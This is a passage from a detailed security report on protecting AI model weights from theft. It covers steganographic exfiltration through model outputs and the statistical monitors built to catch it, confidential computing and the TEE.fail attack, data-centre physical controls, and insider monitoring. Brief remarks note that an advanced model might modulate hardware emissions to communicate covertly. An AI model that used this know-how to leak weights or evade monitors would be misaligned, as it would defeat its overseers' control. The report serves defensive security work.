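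The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 1 percent and the list of contributions as 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to each token independently, an honest answer of 500 tokens would set off an alarm 99 percent of the time at a rate of 1 percent, and 5 percent of the time at 0.01 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the thief hasn't taken over the log or the verification server, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no covert channel such as the timing of replies, so the method solves only part of Lampson's problem.

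In an October 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr set the earlier classifier to raise an alarm at the first token it rated "dangerous". This setup missed every run of an attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, and it raised a false alarm on every matching run of honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this was only one way to apply their method.

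The new alarm combines evidence across answers. The monitor first measures, on trusted traffic, how often an honest answer contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain. In a simplified version, call this rate q and start a score at 1. After each new answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. With q at 0.1 and λ at 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The alarm goes off at 200. After an allowance for error in measuring q, the chance of any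 false alarm is at most 1 percent, provided that the prompts and the serving software stay like those in the trusted traffic.

The monitor caught the thief who lacked the seed in every run on all four models tested, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, where mismatches look normal. The monitor caught that attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it failed to catch it within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

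Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates may slow the theft of weights enough but won't protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in about 8,500 tokens. Leaking two terabytes of weights, compressed sixteenfold, would take 33 trillion tokens. If the thief's 200,000 accounts each received ten pages a day, the theft would take about 68 years, though accounts running AI agents could receive far more.

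### Imitating a model from its answers

A thief may not need the weights if a good imitation will do. He can ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Every interface that gives useful answers allows this to some extent, and checking that the answers are genuine doesn't prevent it, because distillation uses genuine answers.

An egress limit doesn't prevent someone from training an imitation on the model's answers either. A billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes, which can be sent out in nine hours at 1 megabit a second. Brown and colleagues note that imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original, so the loss is smaller than if the weights were stolen. It may still be serious if the original is far ahead of what the thief could build alone.

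The best available safeguard is to limit how much each person can query the model. RAND warned that an attacker could use an employee's stolen credentials to reset a customer's usage counter, so resetting counters should require a separate permission. Keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave also helps, because it gives anyone trying to imitate the model less to learn from.

### Training across several sites

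Developers may want to train one model in several data centres at once, because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The sites then have to exchange updates to the weights, and a full update can be as large as the model. Sending a two-terabyte update every ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits a second, which is 1.6 million times a cap of 1 megabit a second. Sending it once a day would still take 185 megabits a second. The updates are also sensitive, because a thief with the starting weights and every later update could reconstruct the finished model.

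Under the SL5 draft, anything above the cap travels on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across sites infeasible. They suggest one speculative alternative, in which sites do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. That might work for some kinds of training, but couriers couldn't keep up with a run that exchanges updates every few seconds.

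The other option is to exempt the links between enclaves from the cap and rely on encryption to protect them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand a state adversary, even with several encryption devices in a row. An exemption would also give up the cap's main advantage, that it still works after the other defences fail. If someone broke the encryption or took over the equipment at the end of a link, the weights could leave at the link's full speed. Exchanging smaller updates less often would let training across sites run under a tighter cap, but until that works for the largest training runs, a developer has to choose between a tight cap and training across several sites.

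## Keeping weights encrypted from administrators and cloud hosts

A permitted interface limits what users can take out of a server, but the server's administrator can bypass it. RAND's measures for SL2 already call for encrypted storage, with the keys in a key management system, so a thief who takes a drive can't read it. But the server computes with decrypted weights, so anyone who controls its operating system can read them from memory. On a rented machine, the cloud company's staff can also do this through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers.

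Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it isn't yet fast enough for inference (running a trained model) at the size of today's models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the available techniques and found only one practical option, which is to decrypt the weights inside the hardware while preventing anyone from accessing the memory that holds them.

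Confidential computing is a way to keep weights encrypted from administrators and cloud hosts. It uses a protected area that chip makers call a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a secure enclave, which is unrelated to the weight enclave in the SL5 draft. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes confidential computing as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

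### From switching on a server to loading the weights

Suppose a developer rents a server with eight accelerators from a cloud company whose administrator is Carl. The developer keeps its encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, and a key service holds the key K that decrypts them. The steps below broadly follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design.

1. The manufacturer has put a private key sk into each processor and accelerator and signed a certificate for the matching public key. As with Ana's security key, no command reads the private key out.
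2. The server starts up and measures its software on the way. Before each component cᵢ runs, the hardware computes its hash and adds it to a running total: mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)). A change of one byte in any component changes the final measurement m, and no later program can set the total back.
3. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a protected computer within the computer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes how such a machine then checks each accelerator's identity, firmware version and security features. The two agree on a session key, and from then on the accelerator rejects requests from anyone else, including the host.
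4. The confidential machine generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half. The processor signs the measurement together with the temporary public key e and a random number r from the key service: σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ e ‖ r). This signed statement is the attestation, and the accelerators supply similar ones.
5. The key service checks the signatures, the certificates and the random number. It then looks for m on a list of approved measurements.
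6. If m is on the list, the key service encrypts K with e and sends it. Only the confidential machine can decrypt the message.
7. The confidential machine fetches the weights, decrypts them in protected memory and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link. The hardware also encrypts the traffic between the accelerators in the server.

Carl can try to interfere at almost any point. If he starts his own program, the measurement changes and the key service doesn't release the key. He can copy the stored weights or the message containing K, but he can't decrypt either. If he resends an old attestation, it has the wrong random number. He can't take a memory dump because the hardware turns off debugging functions inside the TEE, which also takes away a tool that on-call engineers rely on.

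### Who can still read the weights

| Insider | Can they still read the weights? |
|---|---|
| Administrator of the host machine | No, but they can shut down the service or delete the files |
| Cloud staff who control the hypervisor | No, with the same exception |
| Technician with physical access to the server | Possibly, because commercial designs don't cover physical attacks |
| Administrator of the key service | Yes, if they can change who receives the key |
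| Anyone who can approve programs alone | Yes, by approving one that copies the weights out |
| Anyone who can alter a program before approval | Yes, if the reviewers miss the change |
| Anyone who can get altered firmware signed | Yes, because the firmware implements the protections |

Confidential computing therefore addresses the first two rows, which cover many people on an ordinary server. The remaining rows depend on the internal practices of the developer and the chip maker.

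The key service is the easiest of these to get wrong. Most developers would use the one their cloud company provides, since it can already check attestations. In an example of how this fails from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at the developer, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key's access policy so that the account can decrypt them, without having to attack the TEE. A dishonest administrator could do the same.

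The developer could instead run its own key service on its own machine, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say removes the risk of policy edits. That seems too optimistic, because somebody administers that machine too. The cloud company's staff would no longer administer the key service, but the developer would have to build a secure one and check attestations correctly, and both are hard.

The remaining option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists outside one. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may have to stay in the memory of a TEE that never shuts down, where a power failure could destroy it. RAND's SL5 measures also forbid any backup way to recover keys, so a developer would probably want key services at several sites, each able to pass the key to another after checking the other's attestation.

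For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the simpler precaution of keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. An attacker who gains permission to use the key then has to wait until the service is online, when people are more likely to be watching.

Some cloud companies also restrict their own staff more directly. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which runs its rented machines, to give its operators no access to customers' data, and it includes that promise in its terms of service. Customers can't easily check the design themselves, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has reviewed it.

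### Approving code becomes a way of granting access

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. Suppose Ben writes a new version of the serving program that puts small blocks of the weights into its error reports. If someone adds this version's measurement to the approved list, the server will measure the program correctly, the signature will be valid, and the key service will send the key to a program that leaks the weights.

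The right to add a measurement to the list therefore amounts to the right to read the weights. A need-to-know system has to count approvers among the people with access, even if they have never logged in to a server that holds a model. Anyone who can approve a program alone should also count towards RAND's limit on how many people may copy weights. Changes to the list should need a second person's approval, like other changes to access.

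Approvers need to understand what they approve, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small program that only loads a model, runs it and returns the answers. Every party can read the program's source code because it contains no secrets, and the program rarely has to change because it doesn't depend on any particular model. They also advise starting from an empty system image and adding only the outside software that the program needs, since any of it could contain a flaw or code that someone secretly added.

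Reviewing the source code isn't enough, because servers run a compiled program that may not match it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", since an attacker there can add malicious code after the review. They cite a 2016 conference talk about a build environment that downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

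A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering easier to detect. Two parties compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical byte for byte. To avoid detection, an attacker has to tamper with both builds in the same way. That is still possible if both parties use the same compromised compiler, and the comparison can't catch a malicious line in the source code.

The developer also has to remove outdated entries from the approved list regularly. If a reviewer finds a flaw in last year's version, the developer has to remove that version's measurement. Carl chooses which program the server starts, so he could otherwise start the old version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

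All of this works better for a public service, whose program rarely changes, than for research. For research, a developer could approve only the program that runs the researchers' code and caps its output. The attestation would then cover that program, and reviewers wouldn't have to judge each experiment.

### Firmware and the chip maker's staff

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, including the protections described here. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if the person installing it has complete control of the host. This keeps a host administrator from installing their own firmware, but the manufacturer's staff can still produce and sign new versions.

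A developer has few ways to check a chip's security. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, reports that Nvidia's diagrams show several security processors on the chip whose exact functions are largely undocumented. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests should find a defective batch, but probably not a weakness that someone had hidden on purpose.

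### What current accelerators leave open

Thiergart and colleagues found several gaps between commercial accelerators and what SL5 would require. Their main example is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which relies on a TEE in the host's main processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. If someone breaks into that TEE, the accelerator can't protect the weights on its own. The SL5 draft calls for each accelerator to control access to its own memory, whatever the host does.

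An attacker could also extract weights by combining permitted operations. An accelerator runs many small programs called kernels. One approved kernel might copy a block of numbers to a working area, and another might return that area's contents as a result. Neither leaks weights in normal use, but an attacker who controls the order in which they run could use them together to read out the model. On Nvidia's system, the attacker would first have to take over the confidential virtual machine, because the accelerator accepts commands only from there.

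Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not trust the main processor and has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. The second is for the developer to merge many kernels into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it might complicate the software. The draft does not resolve whether either method can handle training and interpretability research.

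Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in an accelerator's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says they do. *CloakLM* (2026) says that on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips the weights are unencrypted in memory, and the hardware only controls who may read them. According to *CloakLM*, the chip reads the weights every time it runs the model, and encrypting that traffic would slow the chip too much.

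*CloakLM* is more convincing on this point because it gives a reason, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security. The SL5 draft also calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation. This makes no difference to Carl, who can't read the memory either way. It could matter to someone who can open the chip's package, though that is much harder than reaching an ordinary memory module.

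### TEE.fail

Physical attacks are the gap with the clearest evidence, because researchers have carried them out. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the memory encryption behind Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. These technologies create confidential virtual machines on the two companies' processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

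TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, but SecurityWeek puts the cost of the researchers' device at under $1,000. Two other attacks published weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on DDR4's successor, DDR5, so it affects the newest protections that Intel and AMD sell.

TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's accelerators without attacking them directly. Their protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so the stolen keys let the researchers pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads with no protection. A few months later, Thiergart and colleagues named this dependence on the main processor as Blackwell's weakness.

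An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is running the approved program, and the key service will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. If the service accepts any genuine chip, the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that, without entering the developer's data centre. A developer can prevent this by registering the machines it uses and refusing all others. An attacker then has to reach one of the registered machines, so guarding them is as important as encrypting their memory.

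Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. This is consistent with how they sell the technology, since commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as meant to protect against attackers who fully control a system's software, and the products still meet that standard. But a developer that rents machines in other companies' data centers also needs protection against physical attacks, because some insiders there can handle the hardware.

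### The cost in speed

A developer that has to buy many more accelerators to run its models confidentially may decide against it. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead in June 2026 by running the same models with the protection on and off on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they describe their settings in detail and also report unfavorable results.

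| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a model with 229 billion weights on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

Calculations run at full speed, but communication is slower. Each command from the main processor to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer under encryption, and generating one token can require well over a hundred commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling them into a single command cut the increase to 4 percent. Much of the difference between the good and bad results in the table therefore depends on software that a developer can change.

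Encrypted traffic between accelerators is harder to avoid. It explains why eight accelerators lose more speed than four, and why training loses the most, since accelerators constantly exchange results during training. A 10 to 13 percent loss would add roughly 11 to 15 days to a 100-day training run.

These figures may not carry over to the largest models. Each accelerator has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the server can hold about 1.5 terabytes. A two-terabyte model needs at least eleven accelerators, so it needs more than one server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Frontier training runs depend on that traffic because they use thousands of accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the loss of speed on an older Nvidia chip stayed fairly stable,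 but that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on, which is a concern for busy services.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to speed up their programs. Nvidia's software for finding slow code switches off most of its tracing in this mode, because detailed measurements could reveal protected data. Engineers may have to do this work on an unprotected machine with a less sensitive model.

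### From a next step to production

In 2024, RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" among its experts that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. RAND judged the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and included it among the measures for Security Level 4 (SL4).

Two years later, experts still regard confidential computing as a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on, and 14 of them scored the proposals at a workshop. Confidential computing came fourth in importance but isn't among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also reflects each one's difficulty and how much work others are already doing on it. The two reports aren't fully independent, since Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav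 helped write both.

Some of the work has moved from research to engineering. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to production inference on Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's. Smaller companies also sell confidential computing. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) summarizes Corvex's announcement of a product that combines Intel's and Nvidia's protections, the same pairing that TEE.fail defeated.

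Gekker and colleagues still call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". Developers lack a common format for attestations from different manufacturers, and managing encryption keys across many machines is complicated. They also don't know how to investigate a security incident inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), because nobody can inspect its memory.

Current hardware doesn't meet all of RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them. The TEE must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must originate and stay inside it, and its code must be specified in advance, audited and signed. A careful developer could meet the code condition now, and perhaps the key condition, but can't meet the physical one with processors whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. RAND's 2026 design for SL5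 inference centres therefore relies on purpose-built parts, including one-way data links and components mathematically proven to behave as specified. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth in importance.

Most current work also covers only inference, by which time many people may already have had access to the weights. A model trained on ordinary servers exists in readable form before anyone encrypts it for a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or also training the model inside a TEE. Destroying the copies is cheaper, but it leaves the weights exposed throughout training. Training inside a TEE would keep even the developer's administrators out from the start, but Gekker and colleagues still list it as a project for the field to take up.

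## Physical access to data centres and offices

The controls described so far act on requests, but someone standing beside a server doesn't need to make one. They can pull out a disk, attach a device to a port or probe the memory while the machine runs. TEE.fail demonstrated the last of these. Someone in an office can photograph a screen or record a meeting.

Physical access also gets around limits on outgoing data. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. If a technician takes ten minutes to walk out with a full one, the data leaves at about 27 gigabits a second, which is about 27,000 times the rate that a cap of 1 megabit a second would allow.

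A camera is much less useful for stealing weights than for stealing an encryption key or a page of notes on a training method, either of which fits in one picture. A screen of 5,000 hexadecimal digits shows 2,500 bytes, so photographing a two-terabyte model would take 800 million pictures.

### Replacing a failed accelerator

Suppose Erik is a technician for the company that owns the data centre, and one of the eight accelerators in a server has failed. He has to open the server and handle a part that held model weights a few minutes ago, though his job never requires him to know what was in it.

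The need-to-know rule for files therefore doesn't carry over directly, because Erik needs the object but not the information on it. A physical version must allow people to enter a room or handle a part only when a current task requires it, and must ensure that the part reveals nothing to whoever handles it.

If a disk is encrypted, deleting the key makes its data unreadable, even when the disk is too broken to overwrite. An accelerator is harder to wipe because the weights in it are decrypted. One of the Nvidia B200 chips that Asad and Grunseid tested could hold about 9 percent of a two-terabyte model. The chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the chip also has some permanent storage for firmware and keys, and an erase command may not work if the chip is broken.

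A safe repair could go as follows.

1. Monitoring software detects the fault and opens a work order that names Erik, the server, the slot, the failed part's serial number and a two-hour window. Erik's badge opens the machine room only during that window.
2. The control system moves the server's work elsewhere and removes the server from the list of machines that may receive keys. The server clears whatever memory it can still reach and shuts down. An electronic lock keeps the rack closed until the power has been off for several minutes.
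3. An escort goes in with Erik and watches him swap the part.
4. The escort checks the old part's serial number against the work order and drops the part into a locked container. Two people later watch a shredder destroy it and sign the record.
5. The new accelerator proves its identity by attestation. The server can receive keys again only if that identity matches a part the developer bought.

Most of these steps work even if the escort isn't watching. If Erik steals a disk, he gets encrypted data, and if he clips a recorder to a cable, he gets encrypted traffic if the developer has turned on encryption for that link. He could still damage the machine or leave a device for someone else to use later, so the escort has to know enough about servers to recognize a part that doesn't belong.

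Destroying failed parts is expensive because manufacturers often want them back under warranty. If a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent fail each year and each unreturned part costs $30,000, destruction costs $150 million a year. These figures are invented but plausible. The developer can't keep the memory and return the processor, because current accelerators have both in one package. Cutting the power, waiting, and permanently barring the chip's identity from receiving keys is probably enough protection against ordinary criminals. Destruction seems worth the money if the threat is a state that could intercept the shipment and examine the chip in a laboratory.

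At that failure rate technicians would replace about 14 accelerators a day, so the developer also needs an escort who is nearly always available.

### What the SL5 draft requires of a building

Thiergart and colleagues divide facilities into red zones and black zones. Any system with a network connection to protected information must be in a red zone. A black zone has no network path to that information, though it can be in the same building. An office where researchers log in to the developer's isolated network is therefore a red zone, like the server hall.

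Red zones must follow parts of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms that hold intelligence material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell so that nobody can climb in above the ceiling tiles. The shell must muffle speech and have no gaps around pipes or ducts. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them. Those windows must not open, and they need shielding so that nobody outside can read a screen through the glass.

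How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the developer wants to protect only weights and keys, or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproofing, for instance, does almost nothing to protect weights, because terabytes of data can't leak through overheard conversation.

The shielding rules deal with signals that equipment gives off by accident. A working computer emits faint radio waves and draws varying amounts of power, and both can reveal something about the data. The draft requires radio shielding around each red zone and equipment that conditions the power supply. Racks that process protected models need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic:

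reduction in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power before / power after)

A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a signal detectable at 100 metres would now be that faint after about a millimetre. (The formula isn't reliable at such short range, so this only indicates the scale.) Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its machines' emissions to communicate covertly. Emissions probably carry data too slowly to leak terabytes, so the shielding mainly protects keys and other short secrets.

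The draft also bans wireless devices from red zones. The shielding stops a phone from transmitting, but not from taking photos or recording sound.

### Who gets through the door

Every entrance to a red zone needs a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person following the first. Entry requires more than one proof of identity. According to Thiergart and colleagues, these measures prevent tailgating and credential sharing. The claim about tailgating is convincing, but the measures prevent credential sharing only if the door checks a fingerprint or face, since people can lend badges, as Linwei Ding did.

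Two authorized people must be in the red zone at all times, but if the vestibule admits one person at a time, the first to arrive is alone inside. The door system can handle this by keeping the inner door shut until two people have identified themselves, then sounding an alarm if the second doesn't follow the first within a minute. The same has to happen in reverse when they leave.

Only staff at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including staff one level below and all vendors, needs a top-level escort throughout, and the developer must log what they do. These rules depend more on vetting than on need. A custodian with the right clearance could enter a server hall without having any work there, so a developer that takes need-to-know seriously should also have the door system check for a work order.

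Read literally, the escort rule requires a researcher at a terminal in a red-zone office to have either the clearance meant for weight custodians or an escort all day. A developer could end up giving hundreds of researchers the top clearance so that they can work at their desks. It would be better to put the weight enclave behind its own door and apply the strictest rule only to that room.

Alarms cover every entrance, and motion sensors cover the space inside. The draft requires responders to arrive within five minutes if protected material is in the open and within fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. A hall of running servers probably counts as open storage. The alarm prevents a theft only if the guards arrive before the thief leaves, and pulling out a disk may take one minute. Locked racks and a slow exit through the vestibule help by delaying the thief.

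| Measure | What works automatically | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken walls, no windows | Blocks entry and sight lines | Noticing new holes and propped doors |
| Vestibule | Stops a second person on one scan | Refusing to wave a familiar face through |
| Two people present | The door can refuse a lone entrant | Actually watching each other |
| Escort for visitors | Nothing, unless the door checks for the escort | Nearly everything |
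| No wireless devices | Shielding blocks transmission | Searching for phones, including the chief executive's |
| Alarms | Sensors detect entry and movement | Arriving in time |
| Shielding | Weakens signals constantly | Keeping doors closed and seals intact |

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a red zone meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The NSA's premature claims to have completed its own security measures are a reason to doubt that it does.

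### The recorder behind the television

An office needs protection even if it contains no weights. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was hidden with toilet paper, its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around September 28. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

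The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that a grand jury indicted him on October 27. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted.

*Ex-OpenAI Engineer To Be Released On Bond In Bugging Case* (Varona, 2026) describes the room as available only to executives and their assistants. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that it had no camera at the time, but the complaint says that cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that a photograph in the complaint shows him looking behind the television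 on October 5. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device.

OpenAI fired him and said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In November, prosecutors told the court that his laptop held over 160 hours of recordings, covering dozens of meetings in three weeks of September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. The recording device can't have made most of these in the two days before OpenAI found it, so if the dates are right, the rest came from an earlier installation or another recorder. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that investigators found photographs of a confidential partnership document on his phone.

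His purpose is in dispute. Prosecutors pointed to his contacts with Saudi officials, while his lawyers called him an over-curious tinkerer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets, then told a hearing on November 24 that he had trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are compatible, because an engineer may have such material for his work. At that hearing, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to begin on January 20, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

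If the prosecution's account is right, the recordings bypassed every control on weights. A transcript of 160 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute would contain about 1.4 million words and take up about eight megabytes. A two-terabyte model is 250,000 times larger. The transcript would pass through an egress limit of 1 megabit a second in about a minute, though the recorder didn't need the network. Meetings can reveal research results and plans. They can also reveal who approves access to the weights, which helps anyone planning a later theft.

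Several red-zone measures would have done little here. Thick walls don't help against a microphone inside the room, and shielding would have blocked a wireless connection but not recording to a memory card. A door that opened only for people on the room's list, regular searches, and a television without live USB ports would have been more useful. The entry on October 5 is poor evidence about the lock, because OpenAI was watching by then and may have deliberately allowed the entry.

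The complaint also says that Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. A need-to-know rule for a room should therefore cover its calendar. Access to documents and chat should be restricted in the same way. NDTV reports that a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023, and that the company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels available to all staff.

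### What a leased building can still adopt

Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but most of its building requirements take longer than that to meet. Few developers can wait for a new building, and many of their models run in data centres they don't own.

A tenant can adopt the repair procedure within weeks or months. It requires locked racks, cameras, blocked ports, work orders linked to badges, a contract for destroying failed parts, and keys stored where the building's staff can't reach them. None of this involves structural work, but the landlord has to agree that its own technicians can no longer open the racks alone. Motion sensors are also fairly easy to add, as is a vestibule if the entrance has room for one.

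Shielded racks are harder to retrofit. The floor may not bear their weight, and the cooling system may not be able to cool machines through a shield that has to keep signals in. Room shielding, soundproofing and an unbroken shell belong in the original design. A tenant could rebuild a single hall to this standard, but would have to move the machines out first and pay for them while they stood idle.

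Shared equipment may be the hardest problem. The landlord's engineers maintain power, cooling and fire suppression for every tenant and may need access to this equipment at any hour. The draft leaves open how far red zones can share such systems, and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Many leased data centres could qualify after some work if a separate rack is enough, but almost none could if the enclave needs its own building, and the developer would then have to start construction years before it needed the protection. A developer negotiating a lease now can at least ask for a separate hall with its own entrance and cooling, and for the right to rebuild the walls. These terms will be much harder to get once other tenants have moved in.

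## Misuse of access that was properly granted, by staff and by AI agents

Suppose every control described so far works. Ana logs in with her own security key, her access grant is tied to an open ticket, and the interface limits what she can take out. She runs fifty measurements for her project and then a fifty-first for a friend at a rival company. The fifty-first passes every check, because she has a real need for this access and the server can't detect why she wants the result.

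How much harm a dishonest researcher can do with her access depends on the interface. She could take out fragments of the weights within her daily allowance, or collect the model's answers to train an imitation. She may not need to take anything. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public ones. She could use such a model in a cyberattack.

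### What monitoring adds

Monitoring compares what people did with what their task required. It needs a log that the people recorded in it can't edit, so each server should send its entries immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries and has no command for changing old ones. The staff who run that machine should have no access to weights.

The log machine can also chain its entries together, in the same way that a server measures its software as it starts up. For each entry eᵢ it computes

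hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later value. An administrator of the log machine could still recompute the whole chain after making a change, so the machine should send its latest value to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor can then detect a change to anything that was in the log at the last hourly report.

The next step is to compare the log with the ticket. If Ana's ticket covers layers 10 to 20 of one checkpoint, the server refuses requests for other layers, and monitoring software can check how she uses the layers she has. If similar tickets took her colleagues about forty runs and hers has taken four thousand, someone should ask why. Comparing her with her colleagues works better than comparing her with her own history, because a thief who starts early can make odd behaviour look normal.

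For a similar reason, alerts on volume need to track each person's total over a long period. Suppose the limit is 20 megabytes a day and most researchers take 2. If Ana takes 19 every day, an alert set at 20 never goes off, but over twenty working days she takes 380 megabytes while a typical colleague takes 40. Some misuse doesn't show up in volume at all. For example, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI allegedly asked a productivity tool questions about meeting rooms.

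NIST's guidance on insider threats, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their SL5 draft, also recommends using personnel records, citing evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. It warns that this could raise serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

### Five true alerts among five hundred

Even accurate monitoring software will produce mostly false alerts, because theft is rare. Suppose a developer monitors 2,000 staff over 250 working days, or 500,000 person-days. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent person-days, it produces about 500 false alerts a year. One thief active for five days would add at most five true alerts, so only about 1 percent of alerts (5 in 505) at most would point to a theft.

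In general, the chance that an alert is real is

P(theft | alert) = db / (db + f(1 − b))

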